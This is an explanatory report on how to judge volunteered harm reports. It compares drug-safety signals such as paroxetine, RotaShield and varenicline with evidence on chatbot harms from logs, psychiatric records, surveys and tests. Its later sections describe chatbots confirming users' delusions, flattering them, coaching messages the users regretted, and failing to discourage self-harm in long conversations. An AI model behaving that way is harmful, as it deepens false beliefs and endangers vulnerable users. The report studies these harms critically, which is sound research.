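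The users were right that withdrawal could be serious, but researchers still disagree about how common it is. A review by Henssler and colleagues found that 31% of people had some symptom after stopping an antidepressant, or about 15% after subtracting the rate among people who had stopped a placebo. Moncrieff, Hobday and colleagues (2025), in *Evidence on antidepressant withdrawal*, kept only the five studies that had asked about withdrawal symptoms systematically and got 55%, with a confidence interval from 31% to 81%. In *Double counting, double standards* (Baethge, Bschor and Henssler, 2025), three researchers who worked on the earlier review object that this excluded 97% of the patients and disregarded the placebo results. How researchers ask makes a large difference. Moncrieff and colleagues cite a trial of a chiropractic treatment that found 88 times as many adverse events by asking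 patients as by waiting for them to report any.

The emails about suicide are harder to assess:

| Event reported with paroxetine | Emails after one broadcast | Yellow Cards, 1992 to July 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide | 13 | 21 |
| Attempted suicide | 47 | 49 |
| Thoughts of violence or self-harm | 92 | 2 |

One television programme brought in almost as many reports of suicide attempts by people taking paroxetine as health professionals had submitted on Yellow Cards in a decade, which shows that many attempts had gone unreported. The reports don't establish that the drug caused the attempts, because people take it for an illness that itself raises the risk of suicide.

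Medawar and Herxheimer looked for a pattern in 91 Yellow Card reports of suicidal behaviour. Sixteen recorded a reaction in the first week of treatment, two in the second and three in the third. Eleven reports linked the behaviour to a higher dose, and sixteen to severe withdrawal. The emails had also suggested a link with changes in dose, and *Antidepressants and Violence*, a 2006 paper that Herxheimer co-wrote, treats this agreement as support for the link.

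There are other explanations for the pattern. The CSM group pointed out that depressed patients are at the greatest risk of self-harm around the time they first seek help, which is also when many start a drug. Doctors are also more likely to suspect a drug, and so to file a report, when something happens soon after a prescription changes. The group called the evidence on dose changes "not robust" but still advised doctors to monitor patients around those changes.

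Placebo-controlled trials can separate the drug from the illness. *Meta-analysis of efficacy and treatment-emergent suicidality in adults* (2011) combined 61 of them, with 14,911 participants. It counted suicides, attempts and preparations for an attempt:

| Participants | Paroxetine | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| All adults | 50 of 8,958 (0.56%) | 40 of 5,953 (0.67%) |
| Adults with major depression | 11 of 3,455 (0.32%) | 1 of 1,978 (0.05%) |
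| Aged 18 to 24, any disorder | 17 of 776 (2.19%) | 5 of 542 (0.92%) |

There was no sign of an increase overall. Among people with major depression, the odds were 6.7 times as high on paroxetine, but this depends on a single case in the placebo group. With three placebo cases, the rate on paroxetine would have been only about twice the placebo rate. The 2011 paper gives a p-value of 0.058, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. GSK's letter to doctors, *Important Prescribing Information* (2006), had described the same difference as statistically significant. Eight of the 11 people were aged 18 to 30, and all 11 survived.

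The trials therefore give some support to the emails about suicide attempts, mainly for young adults, but do not establish whether paroxetine caused any of the 13 deaths. The clearest regulatory decision came in June 2003, when the CSM advised that paroxetine's risks outweighed its benefits for depression in under-18s. It based this advice on trial data that arrived shortly after the expert group was formed in response to public concern. Volunteered reports had helped to start the investigation, but the strongest evidence came from trial data.

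Paroxetine's withdrawal reactions were real, although publicity had clearly increased reporting. According to the University of Bristol, doctors' reports about the drug rose sharply after each of three *Panorama* programmes between 2002 and 2004, while five regulatory announcements added only about 5%.

### The first rotavirus vaccine

RotaShield went on sale in the United States in 1998 as the first vaccine against rotavirus, a common cause of severe diarrhoea in infants. In the trials before approval, 5 of 10,054 vaccinated infants and 1 of 4,633 unvaccinated infants had intussusception, in which one part of the bowel slides into the next and blocks it. Chance could easily have produced that difference.

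By July 1999, the US vaccine reporting system had received 15 reports of intussusception, 12 of which described symptoms within a week of a dose. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) compared them with the number expected by coincidence. Doctors had given about 1.5 million doses, and about 51 infants per 100,000 have intussusception each year:

1,500,000 × (51 / 100,000) × (7 / 365) ≈ 15

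The 12 reports were fewer than the 15 cases expected by chance, but the CDC knew that many cases go unreported, so the low count did not rule out a risk. Early figures from Minnesota and a Californian health plan also pointed to an excess. The CDC recommended suspending vaccination that month, and the manufacturer withdrew RotaShield in October.

Trudy Murphy and colleagues then compared 429 infants who had intussusception with 1,763 who did not. In the 3 to 14 days after a first dose, the odds of intussusception were about 22 times as high as for unvaccinated infants. The researchers estimated one extra case for every 4,670 to 9,474 infants vaccinated. Because the risk was so small, the makers of the next two rotavirus vaccines each ran a trial with more than 60,000 infants.

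### Varenicline

Varenicline, sold in the United States as Chantix, helps people stop smoking by blocking the effects of nicotine on the brain. The FDA approved it in May 2006, and reports of suicidal behaviour followed. The Pink Sheet's *FDA: Suicide Risk For Users Of Pfizer's Anti-Smoking Drug Chantix* gives an early count of 34 suicides and 420 cases of suicidal thoughts. On 1 July 2009 the FDA (2009) required a boxed warning, its most prominent kind, on varenicline and bupropion, another drug for quitting smoking.

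The reports about varenicline looked persuasive. According to the FDA's alert, *Varenicline (marketed as Chantix) and Bupropion (marketed as Zyban, Wellbutrin, and generics)* (2009), they included events closely linked in time to use of the drug, and cases of suicidal behaviour in people with no history of psychiatric illness. But nearly everyone who takes varenicline is trying to quit smoking, and nicotine withdrawal can also cause agitation and low mood. The FDA (2011) later reviewed two studies of health records, and neither found more psychiatric hospital admissions with varenicline than with nicotine replacement. Admissions include only the most serious cases, however, and the FDA kept its warning.

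The FDA had also required the manufacturers to run a trial, EAGLES, which randomly assigned 8,144 smokers to varenicline, bupropion, a nicotine patch or a placebo. About half of them had a history of psychiatric illness. Among those without one, 1.3% of the varenicline group had a moderate or severe psychiatric event of the kinds being tracked, compared with 2.4% of the placebo group. Among those with a history, the figures were 6.5% and 4.9%, a difference that could be due to chance. The one participant who died by suicide was taking the placebo. In December 2016 the FDA removed the boxed warning from varenicline.

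The EAGLES trial showed that the reports had made serious psychiatric effects seem more common than they were, but it could not rule out a rare effect on suicide. About 2,000 people took varenicline in the trial and none killed themselves, so by the rule of three the true rate could have been as high as 1 in 670. The FDA (2016) described the risk as "lower than previously suspected" but still present, especially in people being treated for a mental illness.

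### GLP-1 drugs

In July 2023, European and American regulators began reviewing reports of suicidal thoughts in people taking GLP-1 drugs, which mimic a gut hormone and treat diabetes and obesity. KSL's *FDA requests removal of suicide warnings from weight-loss drug labels* cites a Reuters search that found 265 such reports about these and similar medicines in the FDA's database since 2010. The European review followed a few reports from Iceland. In April 2024, the European Medicines Agency concluded that the evidence did not support a causal link.

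The FDA's first look at the trials found no link either, but individual trials contained so few cases that the result was very uncertain. It therefore pooled 91 placebo-controlled trials, which had 107,910 participants in total, and found no increase in suicidal thoughts or behaviour. It also used insurance records to compare 1,161,983 people with diabetes who had started a GLP-1 drug with 1,081,155 who had started another type of diabetes drug. Both groups had the same illness, which removes much of the confounding, and intentional self-harm was no more common in the GLP-1 group. In January 2026 the FDA (2026) asked manufacturers to remove the suicide warning from three weight-loss products.

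Those warnings had been on the labels since the products were approved, because of experience with older weight-loss drugs, so the FDA wasn't withdrawing a warning that users' reports had prompted. The evidence is also thinner for people with recent major depression, because several of the main weight-loss trials excluded them.

### How many signals survive checking

Four well-known cases cannot provide a success rate, because they became well known partly through the large studies that followed. Broader estimates depend heavily on what counts as confirmation. In 1982, G. R. Venning followed up 47 anecdotal first reports of drug reactions that leading medical journals had published in 1963, and judged 35 of them clearly correct. But doctors and journal editors had already selected these cases as worth publishing.

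Meera Dhodapkar and colleagues (2022) examined 603 potential signals that the FDA had announced from its reporting database between 2008 and 2019. By the end of 2021 the agency had resolved 413 of them, and 322 of those (78%) had led to regulatory action, usually a label change. In a smaller set from 2014 and 2015, published studies supported only about a third of the actions. The rest weren't necessarily mistakes, because often nobody had done an adequate study, and regulators will add a line to a label on weaker evidence than they would need to establish a cause.

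Withdrawal can also be slow. Onakpoya and two colleagues reviewed 462 medicines withdrawn between 1953 and 2013 and found a median of six years between the first reported reaction and the first withdrawal. In 72% of cases, the supporting evidence consisted of anecdotal reports. RotaShield was withdrawn more quickly, little more than a year after its approval.

### The WEB-RADR test of social media

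The official systems in these cases mostly received reports from people who knew where to send them. WEB-RADR, a European research project, tested whether drug signals could be found in ordinary social media posts. *Assessment of the Utility of Social Media for Broad-Ranging Statistical Signal Detection* (Caster, Dietrich and colleagues, 2018) covers Twitter and Facebook posts from March 2012 to March 2015 about 75 drugs. It uses two reference sets of known problems. The first has 200 already validated safety signals, with 4.3 million posts about the drugs concerned. The second has 62 changes to FDA labels, with 2.0 million posts.

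The researchers applied disproportionality measures and simple counts to the posts and to formal reports in VigiBase, the WHO's international database. They scored each method by the area under the curve, which is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen real problem above a randomly chosen false one (0.5 for guessing).

| Measure | Twitter and Facebook | VigiBase |
|---|---|---|
| Area under the curve, 200 validated signals | 0.47–0.53 | 0.64–0.69 |
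| Area under the curve, 62 label changes | 0.48–0.53 | 0.55–0.67 |
| Validated signals found early, at best | 31 (16%) | 66 (33%) |
| Label changes found early, at best | 4 (6%) | 17 (27%) |

"Early" means before the problem officially became known. The posts did no better than guessing, and Caster and colleagues advised against using this kind of broad search at the expense of other safety work. VigiBase did better but still missed most of the problems. The comparison may favour VigiBase, because experts first find many drug signals in formal reports.

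Later reviews are more positive. *The Value of Social Media Analysis for Adverse Events Detection and Pharmacovigilance* (2024) notes that WEB-RADR recognised reactions mainly by matching strings of text, a basic technique even then, and argues that this severely weakens the project's conclusion. Such a search would easily miss a post that described a symptom as "electric head". Caster and colleagues had themselves suggested that posts could help in neglected areas such as drug exposure during pregnancy.

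*The Use of Social Media in Detecting Drug Safety–Related New Black Box Warnings, Labeling Changes, or Withdrawals* (2021) reviewed 14 studies, most of which found signals three months to nine years before regulators acted. Most of the successes came from specialised health forums, where posts contain more patient experience and less irrelevant chatter. But researchers who search backwards from a known problem will often find an early mention of it, without seeing how many equally early mentions of other problems came to nothing. WEB-RADR is a harder and fairer test because it included false problems.

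Posts may also be a poor source of evidence about the most serious events. *Can social media data lead to earlier detection of drug‐related adverse events?* (Duh, Cremieux and colleagues, 2016) compared reviews on the website AskaPatient with reports to the FDA. Among those about pain in people taking atorvastatin, a cholesterol drug, 2.5% of the reviews and 38.2% of the FDA reports described a serious event. The reviewers were also about ten years younger on average.

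Medawar and colleagues found their patterns by reading every report. They argue that reading hundreds of accounts together reveals connections that a reader would miss if the accounts arrived one at a time over ten years. They proposed testing this by giving experts the same reports in both ways. If they are right, a company that assigns each complaint to whichever employee is free may miss patterns that one person reading all of them would notice.

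### What separated the hits from the misses

| Reported effect | How often it happens anyway | Were users already at higher risk? | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intussusception after RotaShield | About 1 infant in 2,000 a year | No | Confirmed |
| Shock sensations after stopping paroxetine | Rarely | No | Withdrawal confirmed, frequency disputed |
| Suicidal behaviour on paroxetine | Often in depression | Yes | No overall increase, some support in young adults |
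| Suicidal behaviour on varenicline | Often enough for hundreds of coincidences | Yes, in many cases | No clear increase |
| Suicidal thoughts on GLP-1 drugs | In about 5% of US adults a year | Some were | No increase found |

The confirmed effects had few other explanations because they were rare or unusual in people who had not been exposed. A surgeon can see intussusception, and patients are unlikely to mistake electric shocks in the head for ordinary sadness. Some forum users had read each other's descriptions, which could have shaped their own, but doctors had been reporting the same sensation since the early 1990s.

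Timing was of limited help because something else could have happened when people took the drug. Intussusception clustered within days of a first dose, and infants had no other reason to develop it that week. The varenicline reports also included events soon after people took the drug, but those smokers were giving up nicotine at the same time. Similarly, depressed patients had just become unwell enough to ask for help.

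Having a plausible mechanism also did not distinguish the signals that proved right from those that did not. RotaShield contained live virus that multiplied in the gut, so bowel trouble was believable. But varenicline and GLP-1 drugs act on the brain, so an effect on mood was just as believable.

### Where chatbots differ from drugs

A tablet contains a known dose, so Medawar and Herxheimer could look for suicidal behaviour after an increase from 20 to 30 milligrams. Chatbot users decide how long to talk, and what they type changes the replies, so two people who each spend three hours a day with the same model may have very different exposures. An abrupt stop is easier to define, but someone who began shaking and stopped eating when OpenAI removed GPT-4o might have been suffering either from losing the model or from an earlier illness that it had helped to control. Doctors faced the same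 ambiguity with paroxetine and often mistook withdrawal for the original anxiety.

Chatbots also change faster than researchers can study them. More than seven years passed between varenicline's boxed warning and its removal, and the drug was the same throughout. GPT-4o was in ChatGPT for about 21 months. A trial as long as EAGLES would have produced its results after the model was gone, and researchers would then have had to show that the results applied to its successors. But each change to a chatbot has a date, so investigators can compare similar users just before and just after it.

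The largest advantage of investigating reports about chatbots rather than drugs is that chats leave a transcript. Reports about paroxetine passed from patient to doctor to coder and lost detail at each step. In one Yellow Card summary, the coded onset time was 181 days, but the text showed that the man had hanged himself four days after suddenly stopping the drug. With a complete chat log, an investigator can correct such mistakes by checking the original words. The log also contains the exposure itself, whereas no record shows what a tablet did in someone's brain at a given time.

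Drug reporting systems collect reports of harm, while benefits are measured in trials, so the systems' record can't show how often volunteered rescue reports prove right. Some of the paroxetine emails credited the drug with saving a life, but the trials support them only in the general sense that paroxetine relieved depression better than a placebo. The more a drug helps people, the more harm a false alarm about it can do. CPHI Online's *FDA approves removal of boxed warning regarding serious neuropsychiatric events* notes that in EAGLES, varenicline helped more people stop smoking than bupropion or the patch did. If the boxed warning put smokers off the most effective of the three treatments for seven years, people may have died as a result. A mistaken harm signal about a chatbot could likewise take away something that helps people, and mistaken rescue reports could keep a dangerous version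 in use.

The invented chatbot's 60 harm reports look more like the varenicline reports than the RotaShield ones, because suicide attempts are fairly common and some users were already at high risk. The maker should examine its youngest adult users separately, since the paroxetine trials showed no increase in suicidal behaviour across all adults but more than twice the rate in those aged 18 to 24.

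## Measuring how common an effect is without relying on volunteers

The maker of the invented chatbot can search its own conversation logs, and outside researchers can search hospital records or survey a random sample of the public. None of these sources depends on who chooses to report. But log searches, doctors and survey respondents all make mistakes, and when an effect is very rare, false positives can outnumber the true cases.

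### OpenAI's estimates from conversation logs

The figures in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) cover three kinds of distress:

| Sign in the conversation | Users active in a given week | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% (explicit signs only) | 0.05% (explicit or implicit signs, including suicidal thoughts) |
| Possible emergency related to psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
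| Possibly heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

Among 800 million weekly users, 0.15% is 1.2 million people and 0.07% is 560,000. The groups overlap, so adding them would count some people twice.

OpenAI made the estimates by writing detailed definitions of each kind of conversation, consulting outside clinicians about them, and running a detection system on ordinary traffic. It warned that the numbers "may change materially", because small differences in measurement have a large effect on anything this rare. If the detector wrongly flagged one user in 1,000, false alarms would make up two thirds of the 0.15%. If it raised no false alarms but missed half of the real cases, the true figure would be 0.3%. OpenAI did not publish the detector's error rates with the estimates. There seem to be no newer figures, and *The Parallel Consultation*, an August 2026 review of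 patients' chatbot use, still cites the 0.15%.

A weekly percentage also can't be turned into a yearly one. The yearly total could range from 1.2 million people, if the same people had such conversations every week, to about 62 million, if they were different people each week.

More importantly, these counts of conversations about distress don't show how ChatGPT affected anyone. A man who types out a suicide plan adds one to the count whether the reply talks him out of it, encourages him or makes no difference. The rate could rise because people found ChatGPT easier to confide in, even if nobody had become more suicidal. The counts also miss people who attempt suicide without mentioning it to ChatGPT.

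OpenAI has published scores for the quality of the replies, but they come from tests. In OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the August 2025 version of the model gave acceptable replies in 27% of test conversations about psychosis, mania and delusions, and the October version in 93%. OpenAI built the tests around cases that its models were handling badly, and it states that the error rates don't represent average traffic. The August score therefore doesn't show that 73% of users with such symptoms were getting bad replies. This is a further weakness in trend estimates that rely on OpenAI's test scores, such as the one by Mengesha and colleagues. For real conversations about self-harm and suicide, the company announced that unsatisfactory replies had fallen by an estimated 65%, but it didn't give the starting rate. The rate could have fallen from 10% to 3.5%, or from 1% to 0.35%.

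### Anthropic's study of 1.5 million conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for something closer to an effect. The team, led from the AI company Anthropic, wanted to know how often its chatbot Claude might distort what people believe, leave them with moral judgements that aren't their own, or lead them to act against their own values. They analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. To protect privacy, language models did the reading, and the researchers worked from totals and summaries:

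1. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, set aside conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user had malicious aims.
2. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe for each of the three risks.
3. If a risk was moderate or severe, Opus looked for signs that it had come true, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message that Claude had drafted.
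4. Opus then described the behaviour in each conversation, and software grouped similar descriptions so that a model could summarise each group.

A severe risk of distorted belief, which includes Claude confirming a delusion, appeared in 0.076% of conversations (about 1,140). Signs that a user had adopted a false belief appeared in 0.048%, and signs of a distorted action in 0.018%. About one conversation in 300 came from someone who seemed severely vulnerable, for example in an acute crisis.

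In one group of about 50 conversations, users had come to believe, for example, that coordinated surveillance was taking place or that dead people were alive and stalking them. Some had ended relationships or sent confrontational messages as a result, and most still held the belief. In another group of about 50, users had sent romantic partners or relatives messages that Claude had written or coached them on, and many regretted it immediately, typically saying things like "It wasn't me."

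The 95% confidence interval for adopted beliefs is narrow, from 0.045% to 0.052%, but it accounts only for sampling error. Misclassification is probably a much larger source of error. Opus came within one level of a human rater more than 95% of the time, but that is a loose standard on a four-level scale. A program that always answered "mild" would meet it for every conversation except the severe ones, which are the ones that matter here. The researchers say that their rates are not high-precision estimates.

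They think the figures for beliefs and actions that actually changed are probably lower bounds, since people seldom come back to tell a chatbot that its advice went wrong. That is plausible, but false alarms inflate the figures. If Opus wrongly flagged a distorted action in one of every 10,000 conversations, those mistakes would account for more than half of the 0.018%.

Anthropic's 0.076% and OpenAI's 0.07% are not directly comparable, because the first is a share of conversations and the second is a share of weekly users. A single person in a long delusional episode might have fifty conversations. The rate also depends heavily on what people use the product for. About 40% of the Claude conversations concerned software development, and fewer than 1% of those carried a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds, compared with about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle.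 A companion app that nobody used for programming would have a much higher overall rate even if it ran on the same model.

### How users rated these conversations

Claude users can rate a conversation with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Sharma and colleagues applied the same classification to more than 500,000 rated conversations from late 2024 to late 2025. For all three risks, conversations with a moderate or severe risk got a higher share of thumbs up than the average. So did conversations in which the user had adopted a false belief. Ratings were well below average only when there were signs that users had acted, or made a moral judgement, against their own values.

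Nobody rated a conversation twice, so this doesn't show the same people enjoying a conversation and then changing their minds. The low ratings also result partly from how Opus recognised distorted actions. It relied largely on users' expressions of regret, and people who have just written that they regret something will seldom give the conversation a thumbs up.

The high ratings for false beliefs matter more for testimony, because people who think Claude has helped them uncover a conspiracy have reason to be pleased with it, much like the people who wrote to Sam Altman about their extraordinary conversations. Satisfaction is therefore poor evidence that no such harm occurred, and a thousand grateful messages don't offset ten complaints about delusions. But the finding doesn't make gratitude suspect in general, since fewer than 10% of the rated conversations carried a moderate or severe risk.

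The rated conversations also seem to show a rising trend, with a sharp increase around June 2025. But people who rate conversations are volunteers too. As models improve, users have fewer ordinary failures to complain about, so emotional conversations could make up a growing share of the ratings without becoming more common. Sharma and colleagues couldn't check this against a random sample because Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time. A company that classified a random sample every month and kept the counts could follow the trend without keeping the conversations.

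### Psychiatric records

Unlike logs, health records can show diagnoses, admissions and what happened to the person afterwards. For *Potentially harmful consequences of artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot use among patients*, Søren Dinesen Østergaard's research group in Denmark searched more than 10 million notes on the 53,974 patients who had contact with one region's psychiatric services between September 2022 and June 2025. The search terms were "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 misspellings that ChatGPT had supplied. The search found 181 notes about 126 patients, and two researchers independently read all of them.

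The notes for 38 patients were compatible with harm, most often delusions (11 patients) and suicidality or self-harm (6). The notes for 32 described apparently constructive use, such as talking through problems or relieving loneliness, and those for 20 described help with practical tasks. The definition of harm was broad, covering patients who had delusions about a chatbot or had asked one about suicide methods, whether or not the chatbot had made them worse.

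A larger American study, summarised in Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026), used a stricter definition. Zachary Bergson and colleagues searched the records of Vanderbilt University Medical Center and found that, of 215,712 patients who received mental health care between December 2022 and April 2026, 28 (0.013%) had a psychosis that raters linked to chatbot use. The Danish rate for all harms was 0.07%, but it falls to 0.02% when only the 11 patients with delusions are counted, so most of the gap comes from the definitions.

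In 64% of the 28 cases, the chatbot seemed to have amplified existing symptoms, and it rarely seemed to have triggered new ones. The raters judged this on a scale that has not been clinically validated. About 61% of the patients were in their first episode of psychosis. This might mean that people in the early stages are especially susceptible, as the researchers believe, though doctors may also ask new patients more about their recent lives.

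The study's preprint, *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, also describes 17 patients with psychosis who had used AI with no apparent effect on their illness, and another 28 who had delusions about AI but no record of using a chatbot. Some of those 28 may have used one without anyone recording it, and if all of them had, the number of cases could be twice as high.

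Unrecorded use is probably very common. Only 0.23% of the Danish patients had notes that mentioned chatbots. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026) surveyed Americans aged 12 to 21. Of those who had recently spoken to a doctor about their mental health, 27.7% had at some time asked a chatbot for mental health advice. Differences between the two groups in age, country and period can hardly explain a gap of more than a hundredfold.

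Patients often don't mention using a chatbot, and the Danish doctors did not routinely ask. In the American survey, 63% of the young people who had sought such advice from a chatbot had told nobody, and only 16% had told a trusted adult such as a parent, teacher or doctor. *The Parallel Consultation* points out that patients who do mention a chatbot may still withhold what they typed. The Danish search terms would also have missed any note that named only Replika or Claude.

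Under-recording also makes trends hard to interpret. Of the 28 Vanderbilt cases, 24 came after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024. That period made up 57% of the study, so an even spread would have put about 16 cases there. But over the same months many more people began using chatbots, and doctors heard about AI psychosis and started asking about it. In Aarhus University's *New research*, Østergaard attributes part of the rise in Danish mentions to greater awareness among staff.

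Records are even weaker evidence of rescues, because someone whose crisis passed during a conversation with a chatbot may never see a psychiatrist and so may have no record to search.

A clinic can avoid much of the undercount by asking every patient. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* surveyed consecutive patients at a German outpatient clinic over six months. UCSF and Stanford University plan to compare patients' treatment records with their chat logs, which show what they actually typed.

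### Surveys and careless answers

Surveys can reach people who never see a psychiatrist and never write to a company, and can cover help and harm in the same questionnaire. Mental Health UK's *Over one in three using AI Chatbots for mental health support* reports a poll of 2,000 people aged 16 and over in late 2025. About 740 of them (37%) had used a chatbot to support their mental health. Among these users:

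| Reported effect | Share of users |
|---|---|
| Helped them avoid a potential mental health crisis | 20% |
| Triggered or worsened symptoms of psychosis | 11% |
| Gave harmful information about suicide | 11% |
| Made them more anxious or depressed | 11% |
| Triggered self-harm or suicidal thoughts | 9% |

The figure for psychosis, 4% of everyone in the poll, is hard to believe. It is about 300 times the rate the Vanderbilt researchers found among people already in mental health care. Records miss many cases, and respondents may have used "psychosis" loosely. But respondents reported psychosis as often as feeling more anxious or depressed, which is odd because those effects should be far more common.

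One possible explanation is that some respondents said yes to every question, including whether they had used a chatbot for mental health, which would have put them among the 740. Nobody knows how many did this, but if 67 of the 2,000 respondents (about 3%) did, they would account for all of the 9% who reported self-harm or suicidal thoughts, most of the 11% who reported psychosis, and nearly half of the 20% who said a chatbot had helped them avoid a crisis.

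For a rarer effect, even fewer bad answers are enough. Suppose that an effect strikes 1 person in 1,000, and that 1% of the people it did not strike say that it did, out of carelessness or as a joke. In a survey of 10,000 people:

true cases: 10,000 × 0.001 = 10

false cases: 9,990 × 0.01 ≈ 100

share of "yes" answers that are true: 10 / 110 ≈ 9%

The survey would put the rate at 1.1%, eleven times too high. Careless answers that miss true cases would barely lower that figure, because there are only ten true cases. If the effect then doubled, the reported rate would rise only from 1.1% to 1.2%, and most readers would see no change. Surveying a million people would narrow the confidence interval but leave the same error. Subtracting the careless answers works only if the researcher knows their rate almost exactly, because assuming 1.1% instead of 1% would reduce the estimated effect to zero.

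Teenagers' answers may need particular care. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* describes a survey of 3,466 American adolescents in which 14.7% said a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves and 13.0% said one had encouraged suicidal thoughts. According to FAU's *60% of U.S. Teens Have Tried AI Chatbots, 11.4% Use Them Daily*, 13-year-olds reported several kinds of harm at higher rates than older teenagers. Chatbots may treat the youngest users worse, those users may be less able to resist, or they may be more inclined to give a shocking answer for fun. The percentages alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

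McBain and colleagues had a better sample than most because they used a panel that recruits adults from randomly chosen postal addresses. Of the 1,727 young people they invited, 1,009 answered, but only 184 of those had asked a chatbot for mental health advice. Even if none of the 184 had reported a psychosis, the true rate could still have been as high as 1.6%, by the rule of three. The researchers asked how helpful the advice was, but not about harm. Almost 92% called it somewhat or very helpful, though the researchers caution that this may reflect the chatbots' flattery more than good advice.

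Researchers can estimate how many people answer carelessly by including a question whose true answer is always no, such as whether the respondent has used a chatbot that doesn't exist. They can also call back everyone who reports a grave effect and ask what happened. Calling 110 people takes a few weeks, and most of those who ticked the wrong box will say so. People who were joking may keep up the joke, so it helps to also ask to see their conversation with the chatbot.

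A company could also survey only the people at risk. Suppose the invented chatbot prevented 20,000 suicide attempts in a year, one for every 5,000 users. A survey of 10,000 random users would find 2 true rescues among about 100 false ones. Suppose also that, according to the company's logs, 1 million users discussed suicidal plans that year, and that they included everyone the chatbot rescued. In a random sample of 2,000 of these users, the company would expect 40 true rescues and about 20 false ones. The same 1% of careless answers would distort the result far less, because the effect is a hundred times as common in this group. The survey would still miss users who had died, and the company would need a considerate way to ask people about a suicidal crisis, ideally with permission they had given in advance.

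### The smallest rate each source can detect

The table uses the rule of three to give the lowest rate at which an effect would probably appear at least once in each source. But the errors listed in the last column can hide effects far more common than that, or make it look as if such effects exist when they don't.

| Source | Who is covered | What researchers observe | Smallest rate by the rule of three | Main source of error |
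|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ChatGPT's weekly users | Signs of distress in messages | Unknown, since OpenAI gave no sample size | False alarms and missed cases |
| Sharma and colleagues | 1.5 million Claude conversations | Risky replies, and users' remarks about what they believed or did | 1 in 500,000 conversations | Misclassification, and nothing after the conversation ends |
| Danish records | 53,974 psychiatric patients | Harm or benefit that staff wrote down | 1 in 18,000 patients | Chatbot use that nobody recorded |
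| Vanderbilt records | 215,712 mental health patients | Psychosis that raters linked to chatbot use | 1 in 72,000 patients | Chatbot use that nobody recorded |
| Mental Health UK | About 740 people who used chatbots for mental health | Help and harm that respondents report | 1 in 250 users | Careless answers and loose use of terms |
| McBain and colleagues | 184 young people who asked chatbots for advice | Use, helpfulness and whom they told | 1 in 60 users, had they asked about harm | Small numbers, and 42% of those invited did not answer |

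## Testing a reported effect under controlled conditions

Logs, health records and surveys can show how often something happens to people who use chatbots, but they rarely show whether the chatbot caused it. An experiment can show this because the researcher decides which version each person or model receives. In the cheapest experiments, which involve no users, researchers turn a claim from testimony into test conversations, send these to several models and compare the replies.

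### Did newer models lose empathy?

Many people in the #Keep4o campaign complained that GPT-4o's successors were colder. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) tested this claim on GPT-4o, o4-mini (a model built for step-by-step reasoning) and GPT-5-mini. A clinical psychologist designed 14 conversations, eight about mental health and six with an AI companion, each with ten user messages. In one, a 17-year-old discloses self-harm. Each model went through every conversation five times, and a language model scored the 2,100 replies from 1 to 10.

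| Average score | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 | 0.115 |
| Crisis detection (recognising danger and responding to it) | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 | 0.001 |
| Advice safety (avoiding harmful advice and leaving some questions to professionals) | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 | Below 0.001 |

Empathy did not differ significantly, but the newer models were better at detecting crises and worse at avoiding unsafe advice. The gaps were much larger in some individual conversations. GPT-4o's crisis detection score fell to 3.6 soon after the 17-year-old began to talk about self-harm, while GPT-5-mini's never dropped below 7.8. In a conversation about panic attacks, GPT-4o scored 9.68 for advice safety and GPT-5-mini scored 7.64.

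The change that users reported may still have been real. All three models scored close to the maximum for empathy, so the scale had little room to show a difference. Users may also have missed something about GPT-4o that the scale didn't measure, such as its phrasing. Keeman and Keeman suggest that GPT-4o varied more from one reply to the next and that users remembered its best replies. But o4-mini's empathy scores varied even more, and the significant differences in variability that the paper reports are in other scores.

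The test has several other weaknesses. No human rated the replies to check the judging model's scores. The scoring software belongs to a company that the first author founded. The user's messages were scripted and did not change in response to the model's replies. The test also used GPT-5-mini, while many people who lost GPT-4o were given the larger GPT-5.

Keeman and Keeman also reached the models through the API, the connection that programmers use, where a model can behave quite differently. For *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) ran 56 conversations about conspiracies, mania and pseudoscience, half through the API and half in ChatGPT itself. In ChatGPT, GPT-4o showed just over half as much harmful behaviour, such as flattery and reinforcing delusions, as it did through the API, and it referred the simulated user to outside help 40 times as often. But human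 graders still found about three times as much harmful behaviour from GPT-4o in ChatGPT as from the newer GPT-5.

### Tests built from reported delusions

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tests models on the conversations of people who came to harm, using 589 extracts from 18 of the 19 chat logs in the earlier study of delusional spirals. Each model received the real conversation up to one of the user's messages and wrote the next reply. A language model then checked the replies for 16 behaviours, including endorsing a delusion and expressing romantic feelings for the user.

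| Replies | Delusion-related behaviour | Discouraging harm |
|---|---|---|
| Original replies in the logs | 86.2% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4o, run again | 50.3% | Not compared here |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.6% | 63.2% |

The change to GPT-5.4 probably explains only part of the fall from 86.2% to 15.6%. The researchers chose these extracts because the original replies were harmful, and a model whose output is partly random will usually do better when rerun on the cases where it did worst. The second run of GPT-4o suggests that about half of the fall comes from this selection. The estimate is rough because more than a third of the original replies came from other or unidentified models. Anyone who tests a new model on cases of reported harm should therefore rerun the old model too.

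Short extracts can also make models look safer than they are. When the researchers added 350 earlier messages from the same conversation, models failed to discourage self-harm after a user expressed suicidal thoughts 41.1% of the time, up from 30.0%. The people in harm reports often talked to a chatbot for hours, so a test that stops after 20 messages may miss the behaviour they reported.

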